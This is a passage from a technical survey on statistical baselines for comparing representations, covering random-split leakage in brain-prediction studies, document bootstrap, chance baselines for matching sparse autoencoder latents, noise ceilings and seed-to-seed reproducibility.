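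Holding out whole passages also reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The early and late layers predicted best with random splits, but the middle layers predicted best when whole passages were held out. Layer scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A random split can therefore change the ranking of layers as well as inflate their scores, which matters to anyone who uses such scores to decide which parts of two systems correspond.

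*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis. With random splits, the baseline accounted for over 80%, over 50% and nearly 100% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the three datasets of the 2021 study. With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, the baseline scored zero by construction, while GPT2-XL's score fell but remained significantly above zero. The link between next-word prediction and brain prediction was no longer significant among models that take context into account.

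These results come from three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other data and found that only one used random splits. They note that studies with longer, more natural stories often do report a link with next-word prediction.

Better splits don't remove patterns that recur in every passage. A simple model based on position and word rate, plus fixed word vectors for the passage-reading data, still accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in each dataset. Meaning also builds up over the course of a sentence and so correlates with position, which means this result doesn't prove that the shared signal is trivial.

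Comparisons between two language models can have the same leak, although these studies didn't test for it. Suppose we choose each latent's partner on half of the tokens in every document and score the pairs on the other half. In the example with 100 documents, most of the chance correlation of 0.13 would reappear in the held-out half, because it comes from documents in which both latents happened to be active. On new documents it would fall to about zero. Holding out whole documents is therefore safer, both for choosing partners and for fitting a map from one network's activations to another's.

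### Resampling documents

Permuting documents gives a chance baseline. To estimate how much a similarity score would change if we had collected other documents, Suvorikova and colleagues use a document bootstrap for SAEs. It works like the bootstrap over subjects and conditions in RSA, but draws whole documents, keeping all tokens of each document together. The score is recomputed on each draw, and the spread of the recomputed scores gives a confidence interval. When comparing several pairs of SAEs, they use the same draws for every pair because the pairs' errors are related.

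Each document keeps its activations from both SAEs, so the relationship between them stays intact. The resulting interval shows the uncertainty in the real score and is not a null distribution.

The score in this case measures how much two dictionaries differ. Each latent has a weight, which is its share of the SAE's total squared firing strength. A transport plan distributes the weight of A's latents over B's latents. Moving weight between two latents carries a penalty, which is larger if they rarely fire together. The score is the plan's total penalty, and the plan is chosen to keep it low. The weights, penalties and plan all depend on the documents, so all three are recomputed for every bootstrap sample.

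In simulations with a known answer, the 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5% to 95.5% of the time, but much less often when a few rare documents had a large effect on the score. This is a serious limitation for SAEs because many latents respond to rare topics. If a latent fires in 3 of 100 documents, about 5% of bootstrap samples will contain none of the three. Suvorikova and colleagues' smallest experiment, which used SAEs with only 64 latents on a very small language model, avoided this problem because every latent was active in at least 435 of the 768 stories on each topic.

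The intervals also leave out variation between SAEs trained with different seeds. In that experiment, SAEs from different seeds disagreed slightly more on stories about families than on stories about animals, by 0.026 in average cost. The standard error of this difference was 0.0018 from the choice of documents and 0.0038 from the choice of five training seeds. An interval based on documents alone is therefore too narrow for a claim about SAEs in general. In three larger language models, with ten seeds each, the confidence intervals for the difference included zero.

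## Random directions as a baseline for matching latents

Comparing decoder vectors by cosine similarity avoids the dependence between tokens because it doesn't use documents. For the same reason, shuffling documents can't serve as the null. The usual null replaces a dictionary with random directions and matches them in the same way. A single random direction is nearly orthogonal to any given latent, but matching picks the best of thousands, and the best has a cosine similarity clearly above zero.

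### The best of many random directions

Suppose a layer has d = 768 dimensions and each SAE has M = 24,576 latents. In the isotropic null, every direction is equally likely. We can rotate the space so that a given latent points along the first axis, and its cosine with a random unit vector is then the vector's first coordinate. The 768 squared coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation

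1/√d = 0.036

The cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one is nearly normally distributed when the dimension d is large. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains why in an analysis of how SAEs start training. You can produce a random unit vector by drawing d independent normal numbers and dividing by the length of the resulting vector. For large d, that length is almost always close to √d, so dividing by it is nearly the same as dividing by a constant, which keeps the distribution nearly normal.

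Three standard deviations is a reasonable criterion for a single pair chosen in advance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses it for text embeddings, because more than 99.7% of random pairs fall within that range. Here the cut-off would be 0.11, but if a latent is compared with 24,576 random vectors, its similarity to about 33 of them will exceed that.

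To estimate the best of M matches, note that the expected number of random vectors more than z standard deviations above zero falls roughly as M × exp(−z²/2). This reaches 1 at z = √(2 ln M), so the best cosine is about

√(2 ln M / d) = 4.50 × 0.036 = 0.162

This is a little too high, because the normal tail is thinner than exp(−z²/2) alone. Lifshits and Tadevosian (2021), in *Gaussian Assignment Process*, give the standard correction from extreme-value theory. With L = √(2 ln M), it amounts to

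expected best match ≈ (L − (ln ln M + 1.38) / (2L)) / √d

or (4.50 − 0.41) × 0.036 = 0.147. One can also skip the approximations. If F(t) is the probability that one random cosine is below t, the probability that all M are below t is F(t)ᴹ, and the expected maximum is 1 minus the integral of F(t)ᴹ from −1 to 1. The exact density of a random cosine is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), which gives 0.146.

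| Dimensions d | Latents M | Simple formula | Exact expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2,048 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 768 | 3,072 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 768 | 24,576 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 768 | 196,608 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The baseline depends much more on the layer's width than on the dictionary's size. Making a 3,072-latent dictionary 64 times larger raises the baseline by only about 0.03, while quadrupling the layer's width halves it.

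Individual best matches vary around this average with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so nine in ten fall between 0.13 and 0.17. The average over a whole dictionary varies by only about 0.0001, so a dictionary that averages 0.150 would be statistically significantly above chance even if it shared almost nothing with the other dictionary.

The closest pair between two random dictionaries is a more extreme case, because its cosine is the largest of M² = 604 million. In our example, it would be about 0.21. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, work out how the closest pair within one random set behaves, and note that it indicates how strong spurious correlations can get when there are many variables and few observations.

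### How the scoring rule changes the baseline

A common way to compare two dictionaries is to average the nearest-neighbour cosine over all latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) does this for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2,304 dimensions. The isotropic baseline for this average would be about 0.09. Other matching rules need different baselines, some only slightly different and some very different.

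Some researchers ignore the sign of the cosine, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does. Each random vector then has two chances to match, as it is and reversed, which has the same effect as doubling M. In our example, the best match rises from 0.146 to about 0.152, and the average over random pairs changes more, from 0 to 0.029. Ignoring the sign also counts two latents with opposite decoder vectors as a match. Because firing strengths are never negative, these latents push the activation in opposite directions, and it would be odd to call them the same feature.

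One-to-one matching lowers the baseline a little, since two latents can't share a partner. Lifshits and Tadevosian prove that the difference becomes negligible as M grows, at least when the scores are independent and normal. They also show that a greedy procedure, in which each latent in turn takes the best remaining candidate, does as well as the optimal assignment in the limit. The loss is small because even a latent with half the candidates left loses only about 0.006 in our example. The greedy average is about 0.137, and the optimal average must lie between that and the nearest-neighbour average of 0.146.

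The inflation disappears if one chooses partners by a different criterion from the one used to score them. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared SAEs with different seeds on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The standard SAEs had an average decoder cosine of 0.525 when latents were matched by decoder cosine, and 0.496 when they were matched by which images activate them. The second result is arguably more impressive because the matching did not select for high decoder cosines, so its isotropic baseline is 0.03 or less, even if one averages absolute values.

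Groups of latents need a much higher baseline than single latents. In a d-dimensional space, a p-dimensional subspace contains on average a fraction p/d of a random direction's squared length, so a large subspace contains much of it by chance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the squared cosines of the angles between subspaces to measure how closely the spans of particular clusters of decoder vectors agreed across seeds. For random subspaces of dimensions p and q, the expected score is the larger of p/d and q/d.

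| Model | Dimensions of the cluster's span | Agreement | Isotropic baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 318 | 0.761 | 0.686 |
| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 |

The models with the highest agreement are the ones closest to chance.

### Random directions that follow the data

Isotropic random vectors are a weak null if the activations vary more in some directions than in others. Two SAEs trained on the same activations will both tend to learn latents along the directions that vary most. This makes their latents more similar to each other than random directions would be, even if the SAEs have no specific features in common.

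A stricter null draws random vectors with the covariance of the data. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal directions. The dot product of two such vectors has variance λ₁² + λ₂² + …, and their squared lengths average λ₁ + λ₂ + …. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore about

√(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) = 1/√PR

where PR is the participation ratio from the discussion of CKA. It takes the place of d.

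For example, suppose that 68 of the 768 directions have variance 10 and the other 700 have variance 0.2. The variances sum to 680 + 140 = 820 and their squares sum to 6,800 + 28 = 6,828, so the participation ratio is 820²/6,828 ≈ 98. The standard deviation of a cosine rises from 0.036 to 0.10, and the expected best match among 24,576 vectors rises from 0.15 to about 0.40. An average agreement of 0.35 would be more than twice the isotropic baseline but below the baseline for these unequal variances.

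Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, provide evidence that the covariance of the activations matters. They estimated it from 100,000 tokens, drew normal vectors with that covariance and scaled them to length 1. They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with decoder vectors frozen at random values. SAEs with isotropic vectors explained 43% of the variance in the activations, those with covariance-matched vectors explained 57%, and a fully trained SAE explained 85%. So part of a trained dictionary's advantage over isotropic vectors comes from tending to point in directions where the activations vary more.

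The covariance-matched null can also be too strict. Language models often have a few units with extremely large activations, which can reduce PR to single digits. If all the variance were spread evenly over five directions, the best of 24,576 random vectors would typically have a cosine of 0.99, and no pair of dictionaries could do noticeably better than chance. Real decoder vectors needn't be that concentrated, because an SAE can cover a high-variance direction with a few latents that fire strongly and use the rest for other directions. One could instead draw the random vectors with the same covariance as the decoder vectors. This keeps the dictionaries' own concentration, but it may also treat some agreement that training produced as chance. It seems sensible to report both baselines.

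### Agreement that appears after reconstruction has converged

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper by Liu, used an isotropic null to track agreement between seeds during training. Liu derived the null from the distribution of the largest of M random cosines, and its predictions were within 0.03% of simulated baselines in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. The corrected formula above is much less accurate, at about 1% too high in our example and 3% too high for 2,048 vectors in 128 dimensions.

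The main experiment used a small 128-dimensional transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The SAEs' reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20. At that stage, decoder vectors from different seeds agreed no better than random dictionaries, so stopping there would have suggested that the SAEs shared no features. Apart from a brief early spike when dead latents were reset, agreement in TopK SAEs then climbed for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance value. This implies a chance value of about 0.30, which is what 2,048 random vectors give in 128 dimensions.

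Korznikov and colleagues observed that early in the training of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with a final value of about 0.86, but most decoder vectors were still close to their random starting points. This might explain the delay, because two seeds have unrelated starting points. If their SAEs can reconstruct the activations well with only small adjustments, there is no reason to expect their decoder vectors to agree at that stage.

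Liu also tested the Pythia language models. On one layer of Pythia-410M, agreement had seemed to depend on whether the dictionary was large compared with the effective rank of the activations, another measure of how many dimensions they occupy, but this apparent threshold disappeared with enough training. Dictionaries from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank all converged to between 4.3 and 4.7 times chance. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions and a chance value of roughly 0.1, so raw agreement was around 0.5. This is lower than in the arithmetic model, but the ratio to chance is higher because chance is much lower in a wider network.

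These results don't establish how much of the agreement is specific to individual latents, because the null is isotropic. Random vectors confined to about 50 equally used dimensions would also reach a best match of around 0.5, and vectors confined to fewer than 20 could reach 0.73. The agreement could therefore be growing partly because decoder vectors are moving into the same subspace. Comparing the scores with a covariance-matched null at each stage of training would help settle this.

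*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, whose abstract also appeared under the title *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, also measures agreement in firing patterns and in effects on the network. With limited training, decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random baseline even though reconstruction seemed to have converged. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but the other two kinds of agreement lagged behind. The abstract recommends computing a separate random baseline for each score and reporting decoder agreement together with reconstruction, agreement in activations on held-out data, and functional tests.

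### What a cosine of 0.7 establishes

Most studies of agreement between seeds count the latents whose match reaches 0.7 and don't calibrate against chance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) apply this threshold to each latent's nearest neighbour by decoder vector. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder vectors to reach the threshold.

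In 768 dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.7 between isotropic random vectors is 19 standard deviations above zero. Korznikov and colleagues use a bound showing that the probability of a random cosine reaching t in d dimensions is at most exp(−dt²/2), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁸² for t = 0.7. A match by chance is therefore effectively impossible, even among 604 million pairs.

The threshold of 0.7 is also well above the typical best match in the covariance example, which was 0.40. It fails only when the vectors are concentrated in very few dimensions. With 24,576 latents, the expected best match reaches 0.7 at about 26 effective dimensions. Most language model layers probably have many more than that after one removes the units with extreme activations, but this is easy to check.

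A much lower threshold would also exclude isotropic vectors. At 0.25, the same bound gives a probability of about 2% that even one of the 604 million pairs passes. A pair can therefore miss the 0.7 cut-off even though its similarity isn't accidental. For example, a pair with a cosine of 0.5 counts as not shared but is 14 standard deviations above zero. Paulo and Belrose report that only 30% of latents in a large SAE on Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds, but the remaining 70% may include many such partial matches.

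The meaning of a lower average depends on the width of the network. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, treats an average matched cosine of about 0.35 as low consistency, meaning that different seeds find different but equally valid decompositions. In 768 dimensions, 0.35 would be more than twice the isotropic baseline. But in a network with 64 dimensions and 512 latents, one-to-one matching of random vectors would give between 0.33 and 0.37, so the same score would indicate no agreement beyond chance.

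A cosine similarity above 0.7 doesn't establish that two latents do the same thing. At 0.7, the vectors are about 46 degrees apart, and only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared the effects of deleting matched latents in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li measured the change in the model's output from deleting a latent and the change from deleting its one-to-one match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first.

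If we apply the same comparison to what the two latents add at the layer itself, the relative error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ the cosine between the two latents' firing strengths over all tokens, and r the ratio of their overall firing strengths. Suppose the latents fire identically, so r = ρ = 1. With c = 0.7, the error is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6, far above 0.25. Even with the best possible r, the decoder cosine has to be at least 0.87. Later layers could in principle change the outcome, but this simple calculation predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs.

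Li called a match strong if both its encoder cosine and its decoder cosine exceeded 0.7. The results for 2,560 matched pairs in each setting were:

| Setting | Strong matches | Strong matches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 304 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 1,057 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 2,016 | 1,790 (89%) |

No weak match passed in any of the three settings, so 0.7 worked well as a threshold for ruling pairs out. To predict which pairs would pass, Li fitted separate thresholds on a fourth setting and found that 0.71 worked best for encoder vectors and 0.96 for decoder vectors. A high decoder cosine wasn't enough for a pair to pass. When Li kept an SAE's decoder vectors in place and swapped the encoder vectors among its latents, every pair had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 tested pairs passed.

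Li also used a stronger version of the covariance-matched null, training SAEs on normally distributed random data with the same covariance as the real activations. This null reproduces the effects of training as well as covariance. Only one of 5,120 pairs between a real SAE and one trained on random data passed the test. No pair passed when Li randomly shuffled partners among real latents, or when the second SAE had frozen random decoder vectors. The chance rate for this test is therefore close to zero, and the strong matches that failed it were neither random pairs nor interchangeable latents.

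## Agreement between training runs as a reference level

In a layer with 768 dimensions, random directions have an average best match of about 0.15, which sets the bottom of the scale. A score of 1 would require identical dictionaries, and even two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network don't reach it, so their agreement is a more realistic top. If they agree at 0.6, a score of 0.5 between networks is most of the agreement one could reasonably hope for. Similarly, no model can predict noisy data perfectly, so neuroscientists estimate the noise ceiling, which is the score a perfect model would reach.

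### The noise ceiling

In RSA, a model's score is usually its average correlation with the RDMs of the individual subjects. Even the true model would score below 1, because measurement noise and individual differences affect every subject's RDM. Nobody knows the true model, but Nili and colleagues bracket its score with two estimates that need only the subjects' data:

- **Upper bound.** Average the RDMs of all subjects (after standardising them, or converting them to ranks for a rank correlation), and correlate this average with each subject's RDM. No other RDM can correlate better with these subjects on average. The result overestimates the true model's score, because the average RDM contains some of each subject's own noise.
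- **Lower bound.** Leave out one subject, average the RDMs of the others, and correlate the result with the subject left out. Repeat this for every subject. The result is too low, because an average over a limited number of subjects is itself noisy.

A simple case shows how far apart the bounds are. Suppose that N subjects share one true RDM, that each adds independent noise, and that any two subjects' RDMs correlate at r. The true RDM then correlates with each subject's at √r, and the bounds are

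upper = √((1 + (N − 1)r) / N)

lower = r × √((N − 1) / (1 + (N − 2)r))

With r = 0.25, the true model scores 0.5. Twelve subjects give bounds of 0.44 and 0.56, and four subjects give 0.35 and 0.66.

If the best model scores below the ceiling, there is room for a better model. If it reaches a ceiling far below 1, the experiment needs better data. Schütt and colleagues add that when a model isn't significantly below the ceiling, the data can't reject it, but they don't confirm it either. In the simulation by Nili and colleagues where Spearman's correlation favoured two crude category models over the true model, both crude models also reached the ceiling.

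The example also shows that a model can agree with each subject more than the subjects agree with each other. Any two subjects correlate at only 0.25, but a noiseless model can reach 0.5 with each of them.

### Image networks that differ only in their seed

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, found that training itself adds a lot of variation. The ceiling can therefore be below 1 even though artificial networks can be recorded without measurement noise. They trained ten copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their initial weights, and all ten classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of test images correctly. They then computed RDMs for 1,000 images and squared the correlation between each pair of networks' RDMs, which gives the share of variance the two RDMs have in common.

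The networks were very similar in the first layer but diverged with depth, and in the last layer they shared only 44% of the variance. The lowest shared variance was 71% for a second architecture and 62% for AlexNet, a larger network that neuroscientists often compare with the brain. In the small classifier, changing the seed made about as much difference as training on entirely different images from the same categories.

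The networks differed mostly in how they represented individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each of the ten categories and compared the distances between these averages, the networks shared 88% of the variance. Averages over randomly grouped images agreed significantly less, so averaging alone doesn't explain this result. The networks place cats and dogs in similar positions relative to lorries, but differ in which cats they represent as similar to each other. Classification training does little to constrain similarities within a category.

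The reference level also depends on the distance measure. In the same layer, shared variance was 74% with Euclidean distances and 44% with correlation distances. More agreement does not necessarily mean better learning, since agreement was highest after the first pass through the training data and then fell as the networks became more accurate.

Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and basing conclusions on groups of them. Ten networks give 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, since each network appears in nine of them. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* accounts for this dependence when it compares SAEs across seeds.

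### Seeds as a reference for comparisons across models

The same idea applies to SAEs. Suppose we match latents between two language models by their firing strengths and get an average correlation of 0.42, with a chance baseline of 0.13. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds average 0.60 under the same procedure. The cross-model score is then (0.42 − 0.13) / (0.60 − 0.13), or 62%, of the way from chance to the agreement between seeds. Much of the apparent difference between the models is therefore variation between SAEs.

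Agreement across models can exceed the agreement between seeds on one model, so agreement between seeds isn't a strict upper bound. Suppose that both models contain the same feature, and that each SAE tracks it with its own independent errors. If the matched latents correlate at 0.5 between seeds on model A and at 0.9 between seeds on model B, their correlation across models will be about √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67. This is higher than the agreement within model A, for the same reason that a noiseless model can correlate better with a subject than two subjects correlate with each other. The geometric mean of the two within-model levels is a better reference than either one, but it still assumes independent errors, and SAEs that share a starting point or a training set may make the same errors.

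The two comparisons must also use the same kind of SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) trained SAEs of many sizes on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Peng and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model's representations consist of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common.

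If this is right, small SAEs trained on two different models could agree better than large SAEs trained on one model, simply because small SAEs contain mainly common features. A cross-model comparison with small SAEs therefore needs a reference level measured on small SAEs.

### How many latents reappear

The best-known reference levels come from Paulo and Belrose, who count a latent as shared only if both its encoder and decoder vectors match. SAEs trained from two different seeds shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160m and 30% on Llama 3 8B. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160m, making nine in total, and found that about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. The 42% is therefore an average over some latents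 that nearly always reappear and others that hardly ever do.

Latents without a counterpart could still be interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a description of each latent and tested whether the description predicted where the latent fires. Latents shared by more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in the other SAE fired on short groups of characters inside longer words.

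Several training choices changed the overlap:

- Wider dictionaries overlapped less.
- TopK SAEs overlapped less when they kept more latents active per input.
- Longer training increased the overlap.
- SAEs with a penalty on total firing strength overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

These effects help explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller, penalised SAEs, found over 90% of latents shared between seeds.

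*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured the mixture directly by training 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. It counts a latent as stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contain a decoder vector with a cosine of 0.7 or more, and as unstable if at most 5% do. In the main setting, 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, a higher figure than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the model, dictionary size and criterion all differ. The paper also compared types of SAE:

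| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The first two rows reconstruct the activations about equally well. The ReLU SAE has far fewer unstable latents, but it needs almost three times as many active latents per token.

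More training increases agreement between runs up to a point. In the main setting, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a fraction of the usual data and matched them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. As in Liu's experiments, reconstruction became good much earlier than matching did, so SAEs that reconstruct well may still be undertrained, which would make the reference level too low.

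Ghosh and colleagues also point out that encoder and decoder matchings can agree on a partner even when the two latents are only moderately similar, so agreement alone is weaker evidence of a shared feature than agreement plus a high cosine similarity.

### Is low agreement inevitable?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of a model's activations, but not a universal list of its features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this conclusion is too pessimistic and that researchers should make consistency between runs a standard goal. They measure consistency as the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder vectors under optimal one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations reached about 0.80 with suitable training choices.

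This figure is compatible with the 42%, because it is an average cosine and the 42% is a share of latents. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other 40% had 0.575, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass the usual cut-off. The result shows that typical matches can be much closer than the low shares suggest.

Song and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that sparsity can make the solution unique even when there are more latents than dimensions. Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active latents per input, and that in each dictionary, different combinations of k latents always produce different activations. If the data cover enough combinations, the two dictionaries must be identical except for the order and scale of their vectors.

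The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. For a dictionary of m latents, it uses k × C(m, k)² inputs, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, this is more than 10²⁰⁰ inputs. Fewer may well be enough in practice, but the theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve, so it doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

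In a synthetic test with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. By a rough calculation, 16 random vectors in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6 under the same rule, so the standard SAEs may have recovered very little. The TopK SAEs were given the exact number of features active in each input. Nobody knows this number for a language model, and it probably varies between tokens, which may be why TopK SAEs do best in this test but show less agreement than penalised SAEs on real activations.

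*Beyond SAEs* suggests a different cause of inconsistency. An SAE's encoder computes all firing strengths in a single step, which is fast but only approximates the best sparse description of an activation. Training then adjusts the decoder vectors to fit these imperfect firing strengths. The paper's alternative, ConSDL, solves for each activation's firing strengths separately before every dictionary update. ConSDL raised agreement between seeds in several vision and language models, so part of the disagreement comes from the training method rather than the model under study.

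### Unstable latents in reproducible subspaces

A latent can also fail to reappear because several sets of directions describe the same part of activation space equally well. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a position on a circle in a two-dimensional plane. One SAE might cover the plane with vectors pointing at Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and another with vectors halfway between these. Their individual latents would match poorly, although both sets span the same plane.

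*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered nearly all of the 80, but latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The main directions of one seed's unstable decoder vectors captured nearly as much of the variation in a second seed's unstable vectors as the second seed's own main directions did. Some of this overlap must be due to chance, because the unstable vectors still spread over about 60% of the available dimensions. The paper presents shared subspaces as one demonstrated way for instability to arise, and doesn't claim they account for every unstable latent.

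In the paper, deleting unstable latents affected reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even though four times as many unstable latents were deleted to compensate for their firing less often. Descriptions of the unstable latents also tended to mention surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents. A cross-model comparison that weights all latents equally may therefore understate how much of the important structure two models share.

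*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that latents in more crowded regions of a dictionary were more likely to be stable. This was the opposite of the paper's hypothesis and of what the idea of interchangeable directions suggests, since there are more ways to rearrange latents in crowded regions. The study trained TopK SAEs from three seeds on Pythia-70m and measured crowding as each latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, picking the more crowded one as stable would be right about 82% of the time.

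A crowded latent might have a closer match simply because it has more candidates, so the study rotated the second dictionary at random, which preserves its internal distances but destroys its correspondence to the first. After the rotation, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which latents had the closest matches. The stable latents also fired on the same tokens as their partners, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

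The share of stable latents depended heavily on k, the number of active latents. After a billion training tokens, 64% of latents were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but only 3% with k = 256. At k = 256, most latents had almost stopped firing, and about 16% of those that still fired regularly were stable. Anyone reporting a reference level should therefore say whether it includes dead latents. All the runs also used the same data order, which probably made them agree more than fully independent runs would.

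### Why similarity measures disagree

Most of these results rely on decoder vectors, but two latents can be similar by one measure and different by others. Suvorikova and colleagues use three cosine scores: decoder similarity, activation similarity (computed from firing strengths without subtracting the means) and causal similarity, which compares the effects of deleting each latent.

Just as latents with the same decoder vector may never fire together, latents that always fire together may write at right angles. If the rest of the network acts as a fixed linear map J, causal similarity combines the two:

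causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jd₁, Jd₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the decoder vectors. The causal similarity can therefore never be larger in size than the activation similarity. The second factor can be very different from the decoder cosine, because later layers may ignore some directions and amplify others.

For example, suppose two latents always fire together with equal strength, and their decoder vectors are (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), which have a cosine of 0.84. If later layers use only the first coordinate, deleting either latent has the same effect, and the causal similarity is 1. If they use only the second coordinate, the effects are exactly opposite, and the causal similarity is −1. Real networks aren't linear, so the formula is an approximation that works best when deleting a latent changes the activation only slightly.

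Decoder similarity and activation similarity also differ when two SAEs divide up a feature differently. Suppose a latent for French text in one SAE corresponds to four latents in another, all with the same decoder vector but each active in a different quarter of the cases. The decoder similarity is 1 for each of the four, but the activation similarity is √(1/4) = 0.5. Absorption, where a general latent stops firing on some inputs because a more specific latent takes over, also lowers activation similarity. A latent for words starting with L might not fire on "lion", for example. If the missing cases account for 36% of the intact latent's total squared activation, the activation similarity between the absorbed and intact versions is √0.64 = 0.8.

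In Li's deletion experiments on vision models, 12% to 70% of all matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. In the hardest setting, only 50 of 640 sampled latents passed with their partners in all four other SAEs, compared with 368 of 640 in the easiest.

If splitting were the main reason for the failures, a group of latents should succeed where a single partner fails. Li therefore tried replacing each latent with up to eight latents from the other SAE, and then with a fitted weighted sum of all of them. Out of 2,560 pairs, the weighted sum raised the number of successes from 304 to 345 in the hardest setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the easiest. It almost never turned a failure into a success for pairs with low cosines.

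This is compatible with the finding that unstable latents share subspaces, although the two seem to conflict. Two SAEs can cover the same plane with different directions and divide the inputs so differently that no weighted sum of one SAE's latents reproduces the firing pattern of a latent in the other. The experiments also used different models and types of SAE, so it's unclear whether unstable latents in language models would behave the same way.

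Agreement at the layer usually predicted agreement at the output. In one exception, the two latents' contributions at the layer differed by only 18% in relative squared error, but their effects on the output differed by 45%. They still disagreed at the output on new images.

### SAEs that start from the same seed

A reference level from independent seeds is misleading if the SAEs being compared weren't independent. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. They think the good matches between layers probably depended on the shared seed.

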